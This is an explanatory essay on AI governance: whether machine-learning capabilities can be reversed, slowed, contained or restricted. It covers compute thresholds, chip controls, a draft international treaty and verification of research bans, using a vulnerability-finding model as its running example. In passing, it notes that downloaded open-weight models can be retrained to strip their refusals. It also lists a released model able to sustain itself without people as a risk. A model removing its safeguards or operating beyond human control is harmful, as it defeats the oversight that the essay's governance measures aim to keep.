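# Whether Machine-Learning Progress Can Be Reversed or Slowed, and What That Means for Defence

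## What it means to reverse, slow or contain a capability

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It is used in systems that recognise faces, translate languages, write computer code and hold conversations. People can also misuse many of these systems to do harm, which has led to a long argument about controlling them. Some hold that a capability cannot be reversed once it has spread. Others hold that laws, and control over the specialised chips used for machine learning, can still delay later capabilities. A third group wants developers to release their models openly and put their effort into stronger defences.

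The camps often argue about different things, partly because "stopping AI" can mean at least four things, and partly because a capability isn't a single object that someone could switch off. A capability is something people can get a machine-learning system to do at a given level of reliability. So a system that spots a flaw once in a thousand tries has a different capability from one that spots it nine times in ten, even if a well-chosen demonstration makes them look alike.

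Finding vulnerabilities in software is a capability that helps both attackers and defenders. A vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private files. A defender who finds it first can repair it.

### How a model comes to find software flaws

Suppose a company wants a model that finds flaws in a program's code. It starts with a neural network, which is a large number of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and everything the model learns is stored in the weights.

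Training sets the model's weights. The company feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and code, the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each error. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The second stage, post-training, is narrower. For example, the company might give the model programs with flaws that its staff already know about, and reward it for each flaw it finds. The result is a file of weights, and whoever holds that file can run the model and alter it.

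Running the finished model is called inference. For example, a customer submits the code of a web browser, and the model lists the flaws it finds. This takes far less computing power than training did, but the amount varies because a developer can let the model work through more intermediate steps before it answers, which tends to help on hard problems. Developers also add software that lets the model open files, run tests and keep notes. The same weights may therefore be mediocre at finding flaws in one set-up and good at it in another.

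"Compute" means the computing power used for training and inference. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so the price of building a flaw-finder can fall even if chips stay the same. Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A rival firm could submit thousands of programs to the flaw-finder, record the answers and train its own model on them without seeing the flaw-finder's weights. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it can't by itself advance the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few developers who build them.

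*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance from its capability. Performance is a measured quantity, such as how often the model errs when it predicts the next word. Capability is what the model can do in the world. Performance improves smoothly as developers add compute, while a capability such as finding flaws may appear abruptly and is harder to foresee. A training threshold, a legal limit on the compute that anyone may use to train one model, regulates a quantity that inspectors can count as a proxy for the capability that people worry about.

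Control over a model also depends on who has its weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers belonging to the owner or a partner, and customers send requests to it. The owner can monitor the requests, refuse some of them, and cut anyone off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do or make them install a fix. They can also retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals. Open-weight is not quite the same as open source, since many developers publish the weights but not the training code or data. Some owners of hosted models offer only a chat window, others let customers connect their own software to the model, and a few let customers adjust the model without giving them the weights. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights gets about what a downloader of an open-weight model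 gets.

Some hosted models can find flaws in software. In early April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to one, Claude Mythos Preview, to scan their own code. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access.

### The layers of a capability

The flaw-finding capability is in several places at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the technical inputs to any such system as data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people needed to combine them. Once the system exists, the capability is also in its weights and the services that run on them. An authority can try to seize, delete or outlaw any of these. If it can't, its remaining option is to outpace the capability, which for software flaws means repairing programs faster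 than attackers can break them.

Published ideas include the network designs and training methods in research papers, and what security researchers have written about how programs break. A government can outlaw further research along a given line, but it can't delete what people have already read. It can only try to develop defences faster than attackers can apply those ideas.

The owner of training data can delete it, and a court can order the owner to do so, but a model already trained on the data keeps working. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) explains that the data's influence is "distributed throughout a high-dimensional parameter space". This means it is spread across the model's weights, with no single part to cut out.

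A model's weights are stored as a file, so any holder can delete them and the law can forbid anyone to keep them, but each copy must be deleted separately. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how authorities halt running systems, points out that an order binding one party may leave other parties' copies intact.

Governments can seize chips, count them or stop them at the border, because chips are physical objects that come from a small number of suppliers. Sastry and colleagues contrast them with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can share while keeping their own copies. Seizing a chip does not affect model weights stored elsewhere, though it may leave their holder without the hardware to run them.

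Skilled people take their know-how with them when they change employers, and no authority can delete it. The law can, however, forbid them certain kinds of work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers among the measures a government might want.

Services in use are the easiest layer to interrupt, because the owner can switch a service off and a regulator can order the owner to do so. But customers keep whatever the service has already given them, such as a list of weaknesses from the flaw-finder.

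### Four aims behind the word "stop"

The first aim, reversing a capability, means removing one that already exists. American regulators have ordered this on a small scale. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, found that the photo-storage company Everalbum had trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. Ordering the company to destroy the pictures would have left it with the model, so the Commission also ordered it to delete any models or algorithms built from the users' face data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes it from the milder remedy of removing particular examples from a dataset. The order took a capability away from one company but did not affect face recognition in general, so whether a capability can be taken from a single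 holder is a separate question from whether it can be removed from the whole world.

Slowing means delaying the next capability, for example through a training threshold or limits on chip sales. The delay may or may not have an end date. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), distinguishes delay from restraint, a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. Relinquishment is an older word for something similar. The computer scientist Bill Joy used it in 2000 to mean limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. Restraint and relinquishment both apply most naturally to technologies nobody has built yet. A weapon that governments decided against building is therefore an example of restraint rather than reversal.

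Containing a capability means limiting who has it. For example, Anthropic allows only approved organisations to use its flaw-finding model. Guarding a model's weights against theft is also containment, as is keeping a model hosted instead of publishing it.

Restricting use forbids certain purposes but leaves the capability and its holders in place. Laws against breaking into computers already do this, whatever tool the intruder uses. A 2024 court order against the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid combined restriction with reversal. It required the company to delete photographs and the models derived from them, and barred it from using any facial recognition in its shops for five years. Perez treats destroying a model and prohibiting its use as the law's two instruments against a capability that has already been built.

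Proposals and orders often mix these aims. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, perhaps for decades. Halting development would slow a capability, while halting deployment would restrict its use, or contain it if some users kept access. Neither halt deletes model weights, so the definition doesn't include removing a capability that already exists.

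Something similar happened in practice on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to contain two of its most capable models by barring foreign nationals from them. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. To customers this must have looked like a reversal, but Anthropic still had the models, and worldwide access to the publicly released one returned on July 1.

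*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from development of a capability to its diffusion (its spread from the first developers to other actors), then to use, initial harm and wider impact. Slowing acts before the first stage, containing before the second, and restricting use before the third. Reversing has no separate place in the chain, since it would have to undo a stage that has already happened. The boundaries are a bit fuzzy, as the paper counts cutting off a customer who breaks the terms of service as an intervention on diffusion, though the purpose is to govern use.

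For the flaw-finder, the table below shows what an authority or owner could attempt at each layer to achieve each aim, whether or not the attempt would succeed.

| Layer | Reversing | Slowing | Containing | Restricting use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | No means: readers keep them | Ban some lines of research | Keep new methods secret | Little to act on |
| Training data | Delete it, though trained models still work | Withhold it from the next training run | Share it only with approved developers | Attach licence terms |
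| Weights | Delete every copy | Deny rivals a model to build on | Host the model and guard the file | Forbid running it for certain purposes |
| Chips | Seize them, though the weights survive | Cap sales or training compute | Choose who may buy | Monitor or shut off certain workloads |
| Skilled people | No means: know-how stays | Forbid or redirect their work | Bind them to secrecy | Penalise misuse |
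| Services in use | Shut them down, though the weights survive | Little effect on the next model | Admit only approved customers | Filter requests and penalise misuse |

Chips appear in every column, which can be confusing because a rule about chips may serve one purpose well and another badly. Barnett and colleagues address this by asking separately whether a measure restricts training, post-training or inference. They note that if a dangerous flaw-finding model already exists, rules about training matter less, and governments would need to turn to inference, monitoring or limiting what people run.

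### Terms for defence

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean everything society does to reduce the harm from a capability while taking its existence and spread as given. For the flaw-finder, adaptation could mean prosecuting intruders, repairing programs before anyone attacks them, and keeping backups in case an attack succeeds.

How much of this is possible depends on timing. The lag is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it appears in open-weight models. The adaptation buffer is the time between that first appearance and when the capability becomes widely available by any route, including theft and distillation. During the buffer, software makers with early access can search their own code for flaws and release fixes before most attackers have a comparable tool.

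The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers over defenders, or of defenders over attackers, in a domain such as computer security. People measure it by different things, including the damage attacks do, how hard they are to carry out and how stable relations between states are, so *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) casts doubt on whether a single definition is feasible or even desirable.

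End-to-end encryption is a form of defence that scrambles messages using keys held only by the communicating devices, so the company carrying the messages can't read them. Civic action, another form of defence, is organised effort by citizens, workers, courts and local governments to limit how a technology is built or used.

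## The case that capabilities cannot be taken back once they spread

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a flaw-finding model, and a year later governments decide that nobody should have one. The argument that they are too late has four premises:

1. Copying is nearly free. Anyone who holds the weights can duplicate the file for the price of the disk space, and governments would have to find every duplicate.
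2. The methods are public. Even if all the copies disappeared, people who had read the research could train a replacement.
3. The compute needed to train that replacement keeps falling, so more people can afford it each year.
4. Someone always gains by continuing. When one company or country stops, its rivals have commercial and military reasons to carry on.

If all this is true, deleting a model removes the capability only until someone rebuilds it, and a ban won't stop people who ignore it.

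Pilz and colleagues write that releasing a model's weights "causes irreversible proliferation". A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists training techniques that anyone can look up. One of them is Muon, a procedure for adjusting weights during training, which the commenter estimates is about as useful as doubling the compute.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the whole argument bluntly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". The recipe is so simple, he wrote, that powerful AI almost seems to "emerge spontaneously from the right combination of data and raw computation". If one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. If all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going, and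 Amodei saw no way to persuade them otherwise. (He has since written in favour of pacing the frontier.)

Kembery (2024) made an earlier version of this argument, focused on regulators, in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*. Kembery observed that most rules are based on the assumption that a dangerous model needs an enormous data centre that is hard to hide, and expected small models, decentralised training and open weights to undermine it.

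### Who gets a capability first

Falling costs help everyone, including the companies that are already ahead. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, H(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, A(H(*i*)). Combining the two steps gives performance as a function of money:

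*p* = F(*i*) = A(H(*i*))

Chips and algorithms both improve over time, so the same investment buys more performance next year than it does this year:

Fₜ₊₁(*i*) > Fₜ(*i*)

Over time, the same investment yields better performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect, and the same performance requires less investment, which they call the access effect. For example, training a program to classify pictures with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

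To use invented numbers, suppose the flaw-finder costs $1 billion to train at first, and the cost falls fourfold a year. That rate is close to a projection Kembery cites, of a thousandfold fall in five years. After two years a firm with about $60 million can train one, and after five years a group with $1 million can. But a company that still spends $1 billion in the fifth year gets a model that would have cost about $1 trillion at the start. That company probably has capabilities that the small group won't have for years.

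So the biggest spenders should reach a dangerous new capability first. While few people have it, they can test for it, warn others and build defences, and a government can cover most of the risk by overseeing a handful of companies. The leaders are also raising their budgets, which widens the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing from the research group's website, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

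The lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can't do much better than a poor one. Flaw-finding might also have a ceiling for a small program with only a few flaws. Developers also don't all get the same improvements at the same time, contrary to the model's assumption. Companies keep some methods secret, which slows the followers, while theft and open release let them skip the cost of training.

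### How fast training gets cheaper

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take between 4.2 years and 1.1 years. A capability that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would then take 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

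The cost in dollars falls even faster, because chips improve too. Pilz and colleagues report that the number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If that trend continues, the cost would fall a hundredfold in 3.2 years at the slow rate of algorithmic progress and in about one year at the fast rate.

The low estimates are better supported. Kembery cites a study by Ho and colleagues which found that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, or grows 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.8. I wouldn't plan around the 60-fold figure, which comes from a forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. "Catch-up" here means matching a model that someone else has already built. It makes sense that this would be faster than building the first such model, since a follower knows the goal is reachable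 and may be able to distil the leader's model. However, a commenter objected that the method's individual results run from 1.15-fold to over 19,000-fold a year, and into the quadrillions if Grok 4 is included. The commenter also suspected that catching up with Grok or Llama differs from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

The argument holds even at the lower rate of 3-fold a year, because the capability still comes within reach of many more people in a few years. The rate mostly affects how much time defenders have.

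Pretraining loss shows how fast the frontier itself is moving. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on some of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

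This is evidence about the performance effect at one company. It doesn't measure the price of an old capability, and loss can fall because of more compute as well as better methods, so the sevenfold figure shouldn't be added to the estimates above. The acceleration may also be partly a one-off. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and suggests that two years of research and several larger training runs then arrived almost together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that there was little test data.

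### How fast running a model gets cheaper

Someone who downloads a flaw-finding model pays to run it but not to train it. These two costs can change independently. A company might spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, but a newcomer who wanted to build an equivalent would still have to pay for the training.

Estimates of how fast running costs fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that, for a fixed benchmark score, the price per token (the word or piece of a word that a language model handles at each step) may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the score. By another estimate, the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH 500 but only 3.23-fold on a second test, AIME 2024. The table below converts these rates, and the ones for training, into the time a hundredfold fall would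 take.

| What falls | Yearly fall | Time for a hundredfold fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, language models | 2.7-fold | 4.7 years | Kembery |
| Training compute, range of estimates | 3- to 60-fold | 4.2 to 1.1 years | *The Closing Window* |
| Price per token at a given performance | 10- to 1,000-fold | 2 years to 8 months | *The Price of Progress* |
| Cost of a correct answer, two mathematics tests | 3.2- to 24.5-fold | 3.9 to 1.4 years | *The Price of Progress* |

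### Gains that compute rules miss

A training threshold catches large training runs, so it works best when dangerous capabilities need large models. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) looked at test scores for over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% across six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. That score is fairly modest (the best model got 52%), and Puri concedes that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Still, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

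Puri then estimated the compute needed to run campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, basing their size on real cases. Ten V100s, an older data-centre chip that US export rules don't cover, would provide more compute than the highest estimate for any of these campaigns, and would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. The calculation assumes that models with under 30 billion weights are good enough to run the campaigns, which Puri says nobody has fully proven.

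*The Closing Window* says regulators would have to lower the threshold as training gets more efficient, but it expects this to stop working eventually, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Limits on running models have a similar problem. Puri found that ordinary jobs such as transcribing customer calls, predicting protein structures and training spam filters take more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary jobs.

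A limit on pretraining would also miss the gains from post-training. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, which would mean that nearly all the progress between them came after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning (training by reward). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. Lorica adds that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder.

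A limit on total training compute could include post-training, but few proposals limit post-training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify thresholds, with outright bans starting at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, and only one has a separate ban on post-training above 10²³ operations. Without a separate limit, a developer might be able to improve an open-weight model considerably while staying under the overall limit, if the rule doesn't count the model's original training.

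Some gains need no further training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these "non-model gains" and describe three sources:

- **More compute at inference.** A model can make many attempts at a problem and combine them. With one such technique, a version of the Chinese model Qwen with only 4 billion weights matched OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting.
- **Better surrounding software.** Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown flaw in software. Once people know the recipe for a system like this, they can copy it freely.
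- **Restricted assets.** A government could give a model its secret list of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute.

They conclude that rules about models need to be combined with other measures, not that such rules are useless. Heavy inference also requires chips, so hardware controls can limit these gains more easily than a training threshold can.

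### Whether the next capability has to arrive

The premises about copying, published methods and falling costs concern things somebody has already built or discovered. They make a very strong case that a flaw-finding model cannot be taken back once its weights are public. The case is much weaker for a capability that doesn't exist yet, because there is no file to copy and possibly no method to look up. There, the argument rests almost entirely on the claim that someone will always continue the work, but those who want to continue may not be able to.

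Amodei's own essay proposes slowing autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, so that democracies could build powerful AI more carefully. In a footnote, he wrote that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If so, some countries can be slowed against their will, and the claim that slowing AI is "untenable" rests mainly on a judgement about politics and enforcement, which could change.

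Followers may also depend on the leader more than Amodei's essay suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so it covers the gap at about half the leader's former pace. These results come from a calibrated model rather than observations, and the follower still catches up.

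Another reply is that algorithmic progress takes compute. Researchers have to test new training methods to know whether they work, and many fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a finding by Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The estimates of algorithmic progress also come from a period when compute was growing quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling every six months in the compute used for the largest training runs since 2010. Nobody knows whether methods would keep improving at the same rate if the supply of new chips stopped.

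If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, together they are roughly equivalent to a 12-fold annual increase in compute. If compute were frozen, a year's worth of that progress would take ln 12 / ln 3, or about 2.3 years. If the freeze also halved the pace of algorithmic progress, it would take about 4.5 years. This treats compute and better methods as interchangeable, which is only approximately true, but either delay would be substantial.

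How much a compute shortage would slow researchers is unsettled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI has already added enough research labour to roughly double the speed of progress, without compute for experiments becoming a bottleneck. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, though one could still appear later.

Some methods also help much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to describe a technique that saves almost nothing (1.1-fold) in a run of 10²⁰ operations but saves fourfold at 10²⁵. Davidson guesses that this barely weakens the case for AI rapidly improving itself, given how companies probably measure progress. Scale dependence matters more for how capabilities spread, because a group with a small budget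 would get little from such a technique even after reading the paper, and researchers under a compute cap might never discover the techniques that only work above it.

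## The case that progress can be slowed through chips and law

A freeze on compute might delay new capabilities by years, but only if someone can impose it. People who think governments could do so point out that societies have often held back from technologies that looked valuable. They also note that frontier training needs so many specialised chips, from so few factories, that inspectors could count them.

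In the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the historical case by listing technologies that people have delayed or avoided despite strong reasons to pursue them, including human cloning, geoengineering and some medical research. Grace also questioned whether AI is really an arms race. A country may gain from having more missiles than its rival, but not from being first to build a system that kills its own citizens too. So anyone who believes AI is that dangerous has a selfish reason not to race.

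Three years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, drafted a treaty for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, and they argue that even a 10% chance of it causing human extinction would be unacceptable. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. It would have to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

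They admit that governments don't currently have the will to sign such a treaty. They claim only that it would work if governments did.

### Why chips are the place to start

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips, but a new entrant would find it very hard to build such a supply chain in secret.

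Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need so many chips at once. Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100s, an Nvidia chip that they assume performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The table below shows how many H100s would finish a training run in 100 days at that rate, and how easily Scher and colleagues think others could find a data centre of roughly that size.

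| Training run (operations) | H100s needed for 100 days | Could others find them? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | about 120,000 | Easily |
| 10²⁶ | about 12,000 | Probably |
| 10²⁵ | about 1,200 | Unclear |
| 10²⁴ | about 120 | With difficulty |

This helps anyone who wants to limit the frontier much more than it helps anyone who wants to stop a patient group from training a mid-sized model. Algorithmic progress also moves each capability down the table. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the capability drops one row about every two years. A regime that controlled only chips would therefore weaken steadily, which is why their treaty also restricts research.

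### How the regime would work

Suppose a company wants to train a new flaw-finding model after the treaty takes effect. If the training run takes less than 10²² operations, the company can go ahead without telling anyone. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, it must first give the treaty's technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, at the site. The company may use only training techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model starts to show worrying abilities.

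The draft treaty forbids training with more than 10²⁴ operations, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft also forbids more than 10²³ operations of further training on any model that predates the treaty, so a company couldn't get around the first limit by improving an old model.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave a margin because compute is only a proxy for capability, but gains in training efficiency would soon eliminate it. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 would achieve about as much as 4 × 10²⁴ did in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The head of the technical body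 could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to it.

The next step is to bring the chips together. Within 120 days, each country would have to house every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in facilities it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners of large data centres would keep their chips where they are and let inspectors in, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

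The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. People with small, unmonitored clusters could therefore do some training, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. This again depends on algorithms not improving. After two and a half years of threefold annual progress, a single H100 could do what 16 did before.

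Monitors would also track each new AI chip from the factory to its installation in a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Treaty members could buy chips from each other, but would by default refuse to sell them to non-members. This gives countries a reason to join, and it extends the logic of existing American export controls. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual production to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

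The same chip can run an old chatbot or train a new model, so inspectors would need to know what each chip is doing as well as where it is. They would use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and ask operators to declare their workloads, some of which the inspectors would rerun to check. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 techniques, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the cluster could still run models but not train large ones. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues think monitoring devices built into the chips might eventually replace most visits, but they cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop devices that could resist a capable government.

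Most of these methods have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, and American nuclear regulators station inspectors permanently at commercial power plants. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows a measure is politically possible, not that it would work for AI.

Inspections between states look like the weakest part of the draft. A country that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the governing council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host no such veto, although no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. In practice, the two powers would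 rely on their own intelligence agencies, though a refusal would at least look suspicious. Penalties for cheating start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means.

### Checking that nobody is doing forbidden research

The draft treaty would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also forbid work on better AI chips, and on methods for spreading one training run across many small clusters. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative here. They fear that research would steadily weaken the treaty's thresholds, and that a sudden advance could also occur. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed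 for training by a factor of 7.2.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance. Checking is difficult because research needs far less hardware than training does. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more than eight H100s to develop. The treaty would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

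Three things help the inspectors. Researchers need bigger clusters to find out which ideas work at scale, the people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and most of them want to avoid prison. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but describes the figure as speculative.

To find secret projects, Scher would rely first on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Rewards for whistleblowers could follow the American financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, other AI systems could read the code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Inspectors could also examine every large training run for unfamiliar techniques.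 A group that invented a technique on hidden chips would then be unable to use it on the big monitored clusters without being detected.

Secret data centres remain the hardest problem, and the problem gets harder as AI takes over more of the research. A covert project today needs skilled people, who could reveal it. Once AI systems can do the work, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

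### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, examines what would make a regime like this impossible to set up later. It identifies 15 developments in four groups and rates how reversible each is.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
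| Training thresholds | | Training spreads across small clusters; research limits fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less compute, or gain more from inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can sustain itself without people |
| Politics | Companies lobby against limits; states refuse inspection; threats of punishment lack credibility | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads beyond the United States and China | |

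Everything in the last column involves information that people can copy, which fits the argument that capabilities cannot be taken back. Most of the reversible items depend on political will. A reversible failure can still cause an irreversible one. For example, states that refuse inspections for five years can change their minds in the sixth, but by then someone may have trained a dangerous model.

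Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another that could, or be modified to do either. He argues that governments have to act before anyone trains such a model, because their task becomes harder afterwards. Inspectors need to watch a limited number of large data centres before training, but once the model exists they need to watch every small cluster that could run it, and a few chips may be enough to do so.

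Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because its owner couldn't prove to anyone else that it had been deleted. Developers save many intermediate versions of the weights during training and spread copies across many chips. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive. A rival government would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy or stolen one before the inspectors arrived.

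Nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, so Barnett recommends acting early. The measures he proposes for now are fairly cheap and would not stop any research. Governments would find out where the chips are, require location trackers in new ones, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. They would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries and require AI companies to report what their models can do.

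It may already be late for a version of the plan that doesn't monitor inference. The 2025 treaty lets people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, they didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Thirteen months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If that's right, some current models may already meet Barnett's definition. Governments would then have to monitor inference too, which both the treaty and *The Closing Window* describe as far more intrusive.

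### Bans, pauses and pace limits

People now asking for a slowdown variously want a ban, a pause or a pace limit. A ban forbids a kind of system, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. The draft treaty comes close to a ban, since it would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A pause stops work for a limited time. The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for one of at least six months. A pace limit lets work continue, but more slowly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability get built in a given jurisdiction.

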